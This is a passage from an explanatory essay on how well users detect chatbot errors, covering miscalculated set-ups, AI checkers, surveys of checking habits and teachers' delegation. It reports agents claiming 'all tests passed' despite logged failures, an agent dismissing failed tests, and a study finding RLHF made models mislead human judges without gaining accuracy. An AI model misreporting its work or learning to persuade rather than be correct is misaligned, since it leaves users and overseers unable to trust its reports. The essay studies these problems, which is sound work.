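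Agents usually log the commands they run and the results, so users can check an agent's report against its log. In *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, Gong and Chen (2026) give the example of an agent that reports "all tests passed" when its log shows two failures. They tested a small AI model that compares such reports with the evidence and flags mismatches. It flagged 78% of 1,014 coding-agent responses that contained an unsupported claim and 9% of 1,001 that didn't. About half of the responses in this test contained such a claim, partly because the test's makers had inserted errors, so the test doesn't show how often agents misreport. If only 5% of real reports contained one, about two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

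A log can show that a test failed or a file was missing, but not that the agent should have run a different test.

### Calculations with the wrong set-up

Early chatbots produced the digits of a sum the same way as any other text, and often got long calculations wrong. Current assistants usually write and run a short program, so arithmetic errors have become rare. They can still set up the problem wrongly, so that the program correctly calculates something other than what the user needed.

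| Set-up error | Example | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | Treating growth of 5% a year for ten years as 50% instead of 63% | Work out the first two years by hand |
| Wrong unit | Reading a column in thousands of dollars as dollars | Compare with a total you know |
| Wrong base year | Comparing a wage from 2015 with one from 2025 without adjusting for inflation | Ask which year's prices each figure uses |
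| Wrong denominator | Dividing complaints by customers instead of orders | Say in words what the percentage is a share of |
| Wrong data filter | Leaving out customers who have cancelled | Count the rows used |

Some of these errors are easy to notice. If a calculation puts a small bakery's sales at $400 a year, the units are obviously wrong. But a growth rate of 50% looks reasonable even if the correct rate is 63%, and so does almost any percentage calculated with the wrong denominator.

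A calculation can give a misleading answer even when every step is correct. For example, in December a shop owner uploads a table of the 1,000 orders that customers placed in November and asks how long delivery takes. The chatbot writes a program that subtracts the order date from the delivery date for each order, averages the results and gives an answer of 3.0 days. But 100 orders haven't arrived yet, so their delivery dates are blank, and the popular Python package pandas leaves out blanks by default when it calculates an average. The answer therefore covers only the 900 orders that have arrived.

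The 3.0-day average is correct for the 900 delivered orders, but the program has left out the other 100. If those customers have already been waiting an average of 20 days, the average for all orders is at least (900 × 3 + 100 × 20) / 1,000 = 4.7 days. The missing orders are the slowest ones, which the owner most needs to know about. Rerunning the program or redoing the sum on a calculator gives 3.0 days again, and a second chatbot may well leave them out too. The owner can catch the error by asking how many orders went into the average and comparing the answer, 900, with the total of 1,000.

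Whether 3.0 days is wrong depends on the question. It correctly answers "How long did the orders that have arrived take?" The owner didn't say how to handle orders that hadn't arrived, perhaps because they hadn't realized the program would need a rule for them.

People made such errors in spreadsheets long before chatbots. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Herndon, Ash and Pollin obtained the working spreadsheet and, in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), reported average growth of 2.2% instead. Excel had correctly averaged the cells it was given, but one formula stopped five rows too early and left out five countries. This mistake accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from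 missing years of data and from the weighting, which counted a single bad year in New Zealand as heavily as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula mistake but defended the weighting.

Anyone who opened the spreadsheet could see that the formula stopped too early, whereas the weighting was a decision that economists could argue about. Someone who read only the published article could not have discovered either. Chatbot users have the same difficulty when a chatbot returns only a number, or a spreadsheet with the results typed in as plain figures. A typed figure looks the same as a calculated one until somebody clicks on the cell, and it doesn't change when the data does. Users can ask for visible formulas, but they still have to judge whether the formulas are the right ones.

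Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, observed 22 analysts checking an AI assistant's analyses, some of which contained errors. The analysts could read a plain-language explanation, read the code and its comments, or look at charts and tables of the data at each stage. They followed the procedure to see what the assistant had done, and examined the data to see whether the result made sense. The shop owner's error shows why both are useful. Someone reading the code would need to know how pandas treats blanks to spot the problem, but the 100 empty cells are visible in the table.

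People are more likely to use tests when tests are available. Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, asked 211 students how they had checked a chatbot's help on seven assignments. Among students who used a chatbot, 87.8% ran tests on an algorithms task, but only 30.6% did on a machine-learning task and 27.5% on a user-interface design task. The algorithms task required students to write tests, which explains part of the difference. An interface often has no right result to test against. On each task, between 71% and 82% of chatbot users reported checking by their own reasoning, though the study didn't measure how many errors they caught.

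### Checking what the program was meant to do

A computer can check that it carried out the instructions in code or a calculation, but the user still has to check that they were the right instructions, even as software improves. Keles points out that even a perfect proof-checking program can only confirm the statements someone gives it, and that an AI system has to guess what the user meant wherever a request is imprecise. If it guesses wrong, the computer may prove that the program meets a requirement the user didn't intend.

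Checking the specification often takes knowledge of the subject rather than programming skill. The shop owner can't read Python but knows that there were 1,000 orders and that some customers are still waiting. A programmer who knew nothing about the shop might miss the error. This supports the view that users can often judge for themselves what they can check, and it means people who can't code can still catch some errors in code a chatbot writes for them.

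Security is harder for users to check because most don't know which requirement is missing. If the same owner asks for a page where customers log in, it will work when they try it, but they can't tell whether it would withstand an attack. They would catch almost no security flaws themselves, so a figure like the one from Wu and colleagues is more useful to them than advice to test the page. It gives them a reason to use an established login service or pay someone to review the code before customers enter passwords.

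## Whether better models make the remaining errors harder to detect

According to premise 2, users catch some kinds of error more easily than others, and how easily they catch a kind of error does not depend on how often chatbots make it. As chatbots improve, they may also make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect.

The usual explanation is that obvious errors disappear first as models improve. Suppose a teacher asks how many eight-seat minibuses a school trip needs for 46 pupils and four teachers. A weak model might answer "six" and then add up the price of five, a contradiction the teacher will probably see. A stronger model might leave out the teachers, conclude that 46 people need six minibuses, and price all six correctly. The trip needs seven, but this answer contains no contradiction for the teacher to notice.

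The table gives hypothetical figures for 100 answers from an older and a newer model, assuming users catch every obvious error and no hidden ones.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20 | 2 |
| Hidden errors | 10 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 67% | 25% |
| Accepted errors | 10 | 6 |

The detection rate falls sharply, but users accept fewer errors, because the newer model also makes fewer hidden ones. If an update only removes errors, and users read as carefully as before, they can't accept more of them. Accepted errors did rise in the earlier example of an update that halved the error rate. That can happen only if the new model makes hidden errors that the old one didn't, users become less careful, or they ask for things they are less able to judge.

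### Stronger models and AI checkers

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how error detection changes with the strength of the model that wrote the answer. The checkers were AI models, not people. The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and each model both wrote and checked answers. The 4,444 questions came from 12 benchmarks, eight of them in mathematics, one in college-level knowledge and three in reasoning.

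Each model answered every question 64 times, and Zhou and colleagues picked eight of these answers to check, four right and four wrong where possible. The checker saw the question and the answer but not the answer key. It reasoned in writing, then judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect". For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the share of right answers that the checker accepted and the share of wrong answers that it rejected (its detection rate). They compared detection rates only on questions that every model had got wrong at least once, so that the stronger and weaker models' errors came from the same set of questions.

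Checkers usually accepted more than 70% of right answers, and this share rose towards 100% as the models writing the answers got stronger. The share of wrong answers they rejected fell by much more. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly every checker. It also held in further tests with a larger Qwen model and with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

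The researchers looked at individual solutions to find out why. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models more often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, as in the minibus example. When another AI model searched the solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those by stronger models.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result, since detection rates showed no consistent relationship with it. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the result. If the key is wrong for 1% of questions, and a strong model answers those correctly but has 5% of its answers marked wrong overall, then a fifth of its apparent errors are right answers that a good checker should accept. But to account for the whole drop in detection from 68% to 17%, about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's apparent errors would have to be right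 answers.

Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the weak model's errors and 83% of the strong model's. If those rates held for all their answers, it would accept fewer errors from the strong model only if that model made less than about 39% as many errors as the weak one. In another comparison, on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After the researchers discarded the answers GPT-4o rejected, the lead fell to 2.5 points. The larger model was still the better choice, but most of its advantage came from avoiding errors that a checker could catch.

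Pandit and colleagues found something similar in their competition problems, where human experts had graded every step. Three models wrote the solutions, and each of three AI checkers caught the errors of the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4, most easily. GPT-5 wrote more entirely correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, so how hard a model's errors are to detect depends on more than its general strength.

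The newest models in either study date from 2025, so a current checker might catch much of what Qwen2.5-72B missed. AI checkers also differ from people. They may share blind spots with the models they check, because developers train them on similar text, whereas a teacher going on the trip would quickly see that the answer left her out. But a person checking hundreds of consistent-looking solutions will get tired.

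### How people judge convincing errors

A chatbot's errors can also become harder to detect when it becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers people approve of. People had three to ten minutes to judge either a model's answer to a question about a long text or a program it had written to solve a set problem. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

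This goes further than the loss of obvious slips, because the models were no more accurate than before and people accepted more errors in total. The study used small models and people with little time. Since then, developers have relied more on questions with known solutions, where training doesn't reward an answer just for sounding right. Summaries and advice usually have no such solution, so approval by people, or by AI models that imitate their judgements, still matters for them.

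Newer models may also answer questions that earlier ones would have declined. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), published in *Nature*, compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. The larger ones, which had more training in following instructions, gave plausible wrong answers much more often, including on difficult questions where people frequently overlooked the error. The researchers also found no range of easy questions in which the models made no errors or people could spot the errors they made.

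A reply of "I don't know" may be useless, but users won't mistake it for a fact. If a new model replaces ten such replies with seven right answers and three convincing wrong ones, its accuracy over all questions improves, but users accept three more errors. The models in the *Nature* study are several generations old, and not all models tend to guess. In the test with invented species names, the most cautious model almost never guessed.

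A friendlier style can also make a false answer more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a health assistant, which then gave them false information. The assistant was either more or less conversational. It came with either no prompt to check its answers, a small warning icon, a button people had to click before going on, or a button they could ignore.

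People put more trust in the more conversational assistant. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style makes people less inclined to think of machines as mechanical and incapable of judgement. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the effect extended to blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The warning icon alone didn't reduce trust. Only people who clicked a button to verify the information trusted it less, and nearly half of those given the button clicked it.

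Because every answer was false, the experiment measured trust rather than people's ability to tell true answers from false ones. A conversational style might make people believe true answers more readily too. Style is also separate from ability, since a developer can make the same model plain or chatty. Newer chatbots' errors are harder to detect for this reason only if developers also make the chatbots more conversational.

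Having an AI's answer available can make people less cautious. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions they could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. This happened whether they had to ask for the advice or it appeared automatically.

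When people were paid for right answers and penalised for wrong ones, they followed the AI's advice less and declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. The AI was wrong by design, so the accuracy figures show what can happen when someone meets one of a chatbot's rare errors, not that chatbots make people worse at answering questions in general. The wording of a confident wrong answer gives the user no sign that they should say "I don't know".

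None of these experiments measured how many wrong answers the same people caught from an older chatbot and from a newer, more accurate one on the same questions. Wen and colleagues came closest, but their training didn't make the models more accurate. The evidence that detection rates fall as chatbots improve is therefore weaker for people than for AI checkers.

### Harder tasks and hidden steps

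In *On Working with Wizards* (September 2025), published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, management professor Ethan Mollick argues that "competence and opacity rise together". He compares current AI systems to wizards because they turn a vague request into an impressive result, but the user plays no part in the work and can't be sure how they did it.

Mollick describes a video about developments in AI since his last book, made by NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies. He went through it several times to check the facts and found all the numbers correct. His only real complaint was that it hadn't mentioned his co-authors on one study. He also describes how Claude Opus 4.1 converted a teaching spreadsheet about a desk manufacturer into one about a cheese shop. He would have assumed fewer business days per year, but considered this more a difference of opinion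 than an error.

Mollick also asked GPT-5 Pro to criticise the methods of his first major research paper, which had taken him more than a year to write and had passed peer review. In under ten minutes, it found a small mismatch between numbers in two tables that nobody had noticed. He confirmed the mistake but couldn't tell whether the model had done everything else it reported doing.

These examples are better evidence of competence than of hidden errors. Mollick is an expert in all three tasks and found no serious mistakes, though he points out that he can't rule out errors without checking every detail. He also couldn't see the process. One reader objected that this opacity is a design choice. The reader watches a coding agent's steps as it works and often catches it dismissing a failed test as unimportant. Agents' logs can provide similar evidence afterwards. But as Mollick also mentions,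 seeing the steps doesn't help much if the user lacks the knowledge to judge them.

His stronger point is that people most need these systems for the work they are least able to verify. Better models encourage them to hand over that work, so a user may catch a smaller share of errors even if the errors on any given task are as easy to spot as before. Suppose a user catches 90% of the errors in emails and 20% of those in financial forecasts, and the chatbot makes errors equally often in both. If nine in ten requests are for emails, the user catches 83% of all errors. If better forecasts lead the user to ask for equal numbers of each, that share falls to 55%.

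Mollick accepts some of this risk and suggests asking whether a result is useful enough for its purpose instead of whether it is completely correct. That seems reasonable for the cheese shop spreadsheet, which students will use for practice. A bank deciding on a loan to a real cheese shop would need more assurance that the spreadsheet was correct. In either case, somebody has to estimate how often such spreadsheets are wrong to judge whether one is useful enough.

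### Using better models to find errors

A model can make its errors easier to catch by flagging answers as uncertain. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, and it flags 100 answers, including 30 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 100 can find up to 30 errors with a tenth of the work. The 900 unflagged answers contain the other 20 errors, so their error rate is 2.2% instead of 5%. But a user who has learned to trust unflagged answers will be less likely to notice those 20.

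Users can also ask another model to look for errors. GPT-5 Pro found an error in Mollick's paper that human readers, including expert reviewers, had all missed. Mollick could then check it himself by comparing two tables. A specific objection gives the user a small claim to verify, and a mistaken one mostly wastes time.

Approval by a second model is harder to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a checker accepts 95% of the right ones. If it rejects 68% of the wrong ones, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the weak model's mathematics, 3.6% of the answers it approves are wrong. If it rejects only 17%, as with the strong model's, 8.8% of the approved answers are wrong, hardly better than the original 10%. The verdict is "correct" in both cases, so the user can't tell from it alone how reliable the approval is.

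Pandit and colleagues report a more optimistic result. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each grade its own solutions step by step. On nearly every problem, each model graded at least as large a share of the steps correctly as it had solved correctly, and usually a larger share. The researchers conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing one, and that a checker may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

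But the comparison sets a low bar for checking. If a model gets 60% of its steps right and then approves every step, it has judged 60% of them correctly without finding any errors. To score higher at checking than at writing, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The overall scores are a better measure of how useful the checkers were. They imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 79% of the wrong steps across all the solutions, while GPT-4.1, an older model, caught about 14%.

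The errors that AI checkers missed were often gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general equality but proved it for only a single value. The human graders noticed that the equality held at only one point, but Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model, approved the step without mentioning the gap. Giving an AI checker more time to reason may help it find such errors more than collecting several quick opinions would. More reasoning time raised the score of the open model gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick attempts hardly improved the result for the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

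A stronger checker doesn't always solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at answering questions were generally better at checking answers, but the extra ability made little difference on hard questions. Checkers tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the given one. In the hardest group of questions, 39% of the verdicts that wrongly rejected a correct answer contained a mistake in the checker's own solution. Like Evans with his census figure, a checker that works this way can confirm an answer only by doing the work again.

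There is therefore good evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to detect when the checkers are AI models from 2024 and 2025 and the questions have known answers. The same is plausibly true for people who ask a current chatbot about a lease or a rash, but that is an extrapolation. Premise 2 doesn't depend on it, because some errors are already harder for people to catch than others, whether or not the average error is becoming harder to catch. The trend matters more for users who judge a new chatbot by their experience with an old one. Someone who used to find a mistake in every third answer and now finds none has good reason to think the chatbot has improved, but can't tell by reading alone how many mistakes are left.

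## Whether users know what they can check, and whether they check it

Premise 3 is that users can judge what they can check better than they can judge a chatbot's accuracy, and premise 4 requires that they act on that judgement. Surveys, interviews, chat logs and experiments give some evidence on both. People often know whether they have something to check an answer against. They are much worse at knowing whether they would catch an error, and many don't check even when they could.

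### What people say about checking

Most people say they check what AI tools produce. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 and received 890 usable answers to an open question about whether, why and how they check. Three quarters said they check at least sometimes, and a quarter mentioned comparing the result with other sources, often through a search engine. People who didn't check said the task was unimportant, they trusted the tool, or checking would use up the time they had hoped to save. Some had checked at first but stopped once they came to trust the answers.

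Other surveys give quite different figures. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports answers from 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI at least once a month.

| Survey | Always check | Check some of the time | Don't check |
|---|---|---|---|
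| Kelley and colleagues | 13% | 62% | 24% (rarely or never) |
| Ryser and colleagues | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Warren and colleagues | 1.4% | 94.7% | 3.9% |

The share of people who say they always check ranges from about one in 70 to more than one in three. Part of the difference comes from who answered, since Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. The questions differed too. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as reviewing the chatbot's sources, and people may hesitate to claim they check everything when they see such a list.

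People may also overstate how much they check because checking sounds responsible, and they mean different things by "checking". Some of Kelley's respondents described reading the result for relevance, grammar or tone, which wouldn't reveal a plausible wrong fact. Some people in Ryser and colleagues' research said they always verify what a chatbot tells them but also admitted relying uncritically on its summaries. Ryser and colleagues cite a larger study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

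*Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (Fan and Liu, 2026) reports questionnaire answers from 313 university students in China. Of these students, 91.6% agreed that they verify AI output, and 74.4% agreed that they had become better at evaluating its accuracy. The gap doesn't prove that students overrate their checks, because those who already judged accuracy well had little room to improve.

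Fan and Liu's interviews with 18 students give a better idea of what students may mean when they truthfully say they verify AI output. One student looked up each cited paper to see whether it existed. Another compared the answers of several AI tools and treated agreement as confirmation, although the tools may make the same mistake. A third had accepted a wrong answer about tax law, an unfamiliar subject, and concluded that judging such answers takes knowledge of the field.

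### Checking when something looks wrong

In Kelley's survey, 99 of the 890 answers (11%) mentioned checking when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what the person knows. More people may do this than mentioned it. One of Ryser's respondents wrote about following "my gut instinct" when an answer seems strange.

The habit of checking only answers that look odd misses errors that are hard to notice, even when they are easy to check. Suppose a chatbot gives a traveller 100 wrong opening hours over the years. Forty look odd, such as a museum opening at 3 a.m., and 60 look normal, such as a 6 p.m. closing time for a museum that closes at 5. The traveller could check any of them on the museum's website within a minute. If he looks up only the odd ones, he catches 40 errors and accepts 60. Kelley and colleagues warn of the same problem in their discussion.

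People who check only the answers they find suspicious also get a misleading picture of how well they spot errors. The traveller will find that many suspicious answers are wrong, and may conclude that they are good at this. They won't learn about errors that looked normal unless they run into the consequences, such as a closed museum. In Ryser's survey, 18% of users said they had never encountered a hallucination and 14% weren't sure. Among those who had, more than half said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content, so the errors people know about are largely the ones that looked bad.

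Suspicion takes no effort and catches obvious mistakes, so users have no reason to ignore it. But they need some other reason to check answers that look fine, such as the kind of answer or the stakes. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content, 51.6% numbers and 47.7% work-related output. Anyone who actually follows such a rule will also look up a closing time that seems plausible. One of Ryser's respondents described a more flexible rule of checking more readily when an error would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed more illogical. The first two conditions can prompt users to check an answer that seems reasonable.

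### What people do

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 replies that people sent after a chatbot made a claim or recommendation they could have checked. The conversations came from one collection of publicly shared chats and another of chats that users had agreed to contribute. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of the replies, and carried on without visibly questioning it in the rest.

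This percentage is a poor measure of checking. The logs don't record whether someone opened a source or searched the web, which are the best checks. The percentage also includes replies like "Are you sure?", which only ask the chatbot to check itself. An AI model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it labelled as questioning the answer, but nobody measured how many it missed.

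The logs are better evidence of how unevenly people question answers. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned 71% or more of the answers. Conversations that began with a technical problem were over twice as likely to be in that tenth as those that began with a writing task (14.0% against 5.2%). Users often see a technical fix fail, which gives them a reason to object, but they get no such sign when a paragraph contains a wrong date.

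As with Google's AI summaries, few people open the sources chatbots provide. In a user study of several chatbots, reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, pointing at them about 22% of the time and clicking them about 12% of the time. Participants were still highly satisfied with the answers.

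In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. They made about half of those answers wrong. A button below the chatbot opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited, so the researchers could see when people looked elsewhere.

Most participants consulted websites other than AI tools either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63), while 54 did so for only some. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people consulted another source. People who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere. The participants knew that the extension was recording them and had a search button in front of them, so they may have checked more than they would at home.

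In these searches, people who visited more websites were no more accurate, probably because the researchers had chosen questions on which the web is misleading. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several websites wrongly call it the first. Someone who checked the chatbot's answer of "elephants" on one of these pages would have found the same mistake.

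Such a question is hard for most users to verify, even though anyone can search for it, because a quick search often doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The participants could hardly have known that before they searched, which is a problem for premise 3. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of them, so the study doesn't show that consulting another AI tool improves accuracy.

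### Knowing whether there is a standard

The best support for premise 3 comes from interviews with teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and a student about which parts of their work they would hand to a chatbot. Nine teachers accepted drafts or more substantial help with lesson plans, and nine did with quizzes and tests. None accepted learning objectives drafted by a chatbot. Teachers can check a planned activity against the syllabus and the lesson's objectives, but the objectives are themselves the standard for the rest of the plan.

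Farooq and colleagues call this pattern "standard-anchored delegation". A teacher hands over part of a task when an outside standard, such as a textbook or marking scheme, defines a correct result and the teacher can apply it. One teacher asked for a test paper of twelve questions, and only three or four matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests because he could check each question against the book. Someone who knew only that about 70% of the questions were unusable would probably have advised him to stop.

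Users need the knowledge to use a textbook as well as the textbook itself. Another teacher, with 17 years' experience, relied on AI to prepare an unfamiliar topic and failed twice to teach it. The lesson worked only after the teacher, who now reads the textbook first and uses AI afterwards, went back to the textbook.

Some teachers refused help that they could easily have checked. A quiz with an answer key is about as easy to check as any schoolwork, yet only one of the six government-school teachers would let AI do a substantial part of the marking, compared with four of the five at private schools. Several who refused said that marking should show the teacher's own effort, or that students would see AI marking as a shortcut. Eleven of the 13 teachers also kept AI out of encouraging and emotionally supporting students. They may have lacked a standard for judging a kind message, or felt that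 kindness should come from a person.

Verifiability explains much, but not all, of what these teachers delegated. The evidence is limited to what a few teachers said in interviews. The researchers didn't watch them work or count the errors they caught. The interviews do show that people can sort their tasks by whether they have a standard to check the output against, without knowing anything about how language models work.

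### Overrating one's own checks

In Warren's survey, 95.4% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of the answers they get from chatbots, and 44.7% were quite or extremely confident. The survey didn't test whether their confidence was justified.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared 86 programmers' confidence with the errors they caught. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and stops the program if it isn't. The participants, about two thirds of them professional developers, saw short Python functions, each with a description and an AI-written assertion, and decided whether the assertion was correct.

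The programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, which is somewhat better than chance. If half of all assertions are wrong, as was roughly the case here, about 41% of those that such a programmer approves are wrong. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions, and they were no less confident when they judged wrongly.

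The gap was largest for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, each only once. Of the participants who saw a correct assertion for it, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one caught the mistake. The incorrect assertion requires a number that appears twice in the first list to appear twice in the result. Anyone who thought of a list with a repeated number could easily have checked this. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1].

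Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, they had worked through a counterexample. In 14 of those 18 cases, they used it to confirm an impression they already had, so they too mostly checked when they were already suspicious. In the main experiment, people who missed an error took an average of 97 seconds to answer, compared with 123 seconds for those who caught one. Plain-language explanations didn't improve accuracy, and incomplete ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

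Everyone in this experiment was trying to find errors, so laziness can't explain the result. At work, a programmer could run the assertion on a few inputs and would probably catch more errors. The task was also unusual, and people may be better at judging their own checks when they look up a train time or add up a bill.

General experience doesn't seem to help much. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice with assertions predicted accuracy, although a study of 86 people could miss a modest effect. Yazan and colleagues report that people in the web-search experiment who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer about it. For example, someone who has heard of the elephant study may feel well informed and see no reason to doubt the answer "elephants".

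Experts do better than chance at telling errors from correct output. In *EduPanel*, experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating in 77% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Knowing the particular case in detail can help much more, as when Illingworth spotted the invented 27% in a summary of his own paper.

### Why people skip checks they could make

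Skipping a check can be reasonable. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) explained people's reliance on AI by how they weigh benefits against drawbacks. As Farooq and colleagues summarise it, people decide strategically whether to verify an AI system's output, and how much they over-rely on it depends on how difficult the task and the system's explanation are. On this account, people will check more if checking becomes easier or an error would harm them more. That fits Kelley's respondents, who skipped checks on unimportant tasks or because they were using AI to save time.

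But people make this choice using their own estimates, which may be wrong. As Lijo's example showed, someone who underestimates the error rate checks too little. Someone who overrates their own check makes a different mistake. Suppose 10% of the answers are wrong, each error would cost the user $50, and a check takes $1 worth of time. If the check caught 80% of errors, as the user believes, it would save $4 per answer. If it actually catches only 20%, it saves $1, which is no more than it costs, and the user accepts most of the errors while believing they have caught them.

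People who trust chatbots presumably expect fewer errors, so their low rate of checking fits this account. The six questions in that experiment also had similar stakes, so someone who weighed the effort of checking against its benefits had little reason to check some answers and not others. An apparently fixed habit may therefore partly reflect people making the same calculation for each question.

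People don't always choose deliberately whether to check, however. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without paying enough attention to other evidence. In a 2017 research review, Lyell and Coiera linked this bias to "verification complexity", roughly the mental effort needed to check the advice. A tired nurse may accept a computer's suggested dose without considering whether a check is worth the effort. Making the check simpler could help whether or not the choice is deliberate, but telling people about the effort and benefits of checking helps only if they stop to think about them.

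Checking also takes time that an employer may not have planned for. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported that AI had shifted their effort from producing material to verifying it and fitting it into their work, and that lack of time limited how critically they could think. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in themselves reported more. These are self-reports too, and the programmers' results suggest that self-confidence is a poor guide to how many errors someone catches.

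The teachers in Punjab show how much the time available for checking can vary. One government-school teacher had classes of 50 to 70 pupils and also worked on polio campaigns, elections and exam supervision, so the pupils missed a month of lessons. This teacher expected that colleagues returning to such a backlog would stop considering whether using AI did harm. Some private schools gave their staff planning software and training. Two teachers with the same textbook and knowledge may therefore differ in what they can verify because one has more time.

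### Judging the chatbot's accuracy instead

Premise 3 is a comparison, so it could still be true if people judge a chatbot's accuracy even worse than they judge their own checks. There is some evidence that they judge accuracy badly. After each question in the web-search experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. Those who rated a question as harder rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall. They were also more likely to consult a website, so their beliefs about accuracy seem to have affected what they checked.

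People gave the rating after they had answered, so it wasn't a true prediction. Someone might have rated a question as difficult because they had found a website that contradicted the chatbot. Ryser and colleagues also cite work by Steyvers and colleagues suggesting that fluent, confident answers lead users to overestimate a model's reliability.

People can also misunderstand accuracy information. Warren and colleagues showed eight AI users mock-ups of a chatbot that displayed its confidence in an answer as a percentage, such as 85%. Some took this as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how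 common each interpretation is, but any of these interpretations could lead a user to check the wrong answers.

Feedback makes accuracy easier to judge, as it did for the workers in the assembly-line game. Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, in which labels showing a chatbot's confidence or sources slightly changed how people saw it. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the chatbot's answer was right. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback unless they check the answers.

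A tenant knows whether she has the lease, and a traveller knows whether he reads Vietnamese, but neither can see how often the chatbot misreads a clause or mistranslates a word. Premise 3 is therefore plausible if it means that users know whether they have something to check an answer against and the basic knowledge to do so. It is much less secure if it means that users know how many errors they would catch. Researchers can measure and publish a chatbot's error rate, but users can't look up their own detection rate in a published figure.

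None of these studies asked the same people to predict both how many of a chatbot's answers are wrong and how many of those errors they would catch. To test premise 3 directly, researchers could ask people for both predictions on a range of tasks, let them check the answers, and then compare the predictions with the results. If the premise is right, people should predict their own detection rate more accurately than the chatbot's error rate.

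## Asking for answers in a form that can be checked

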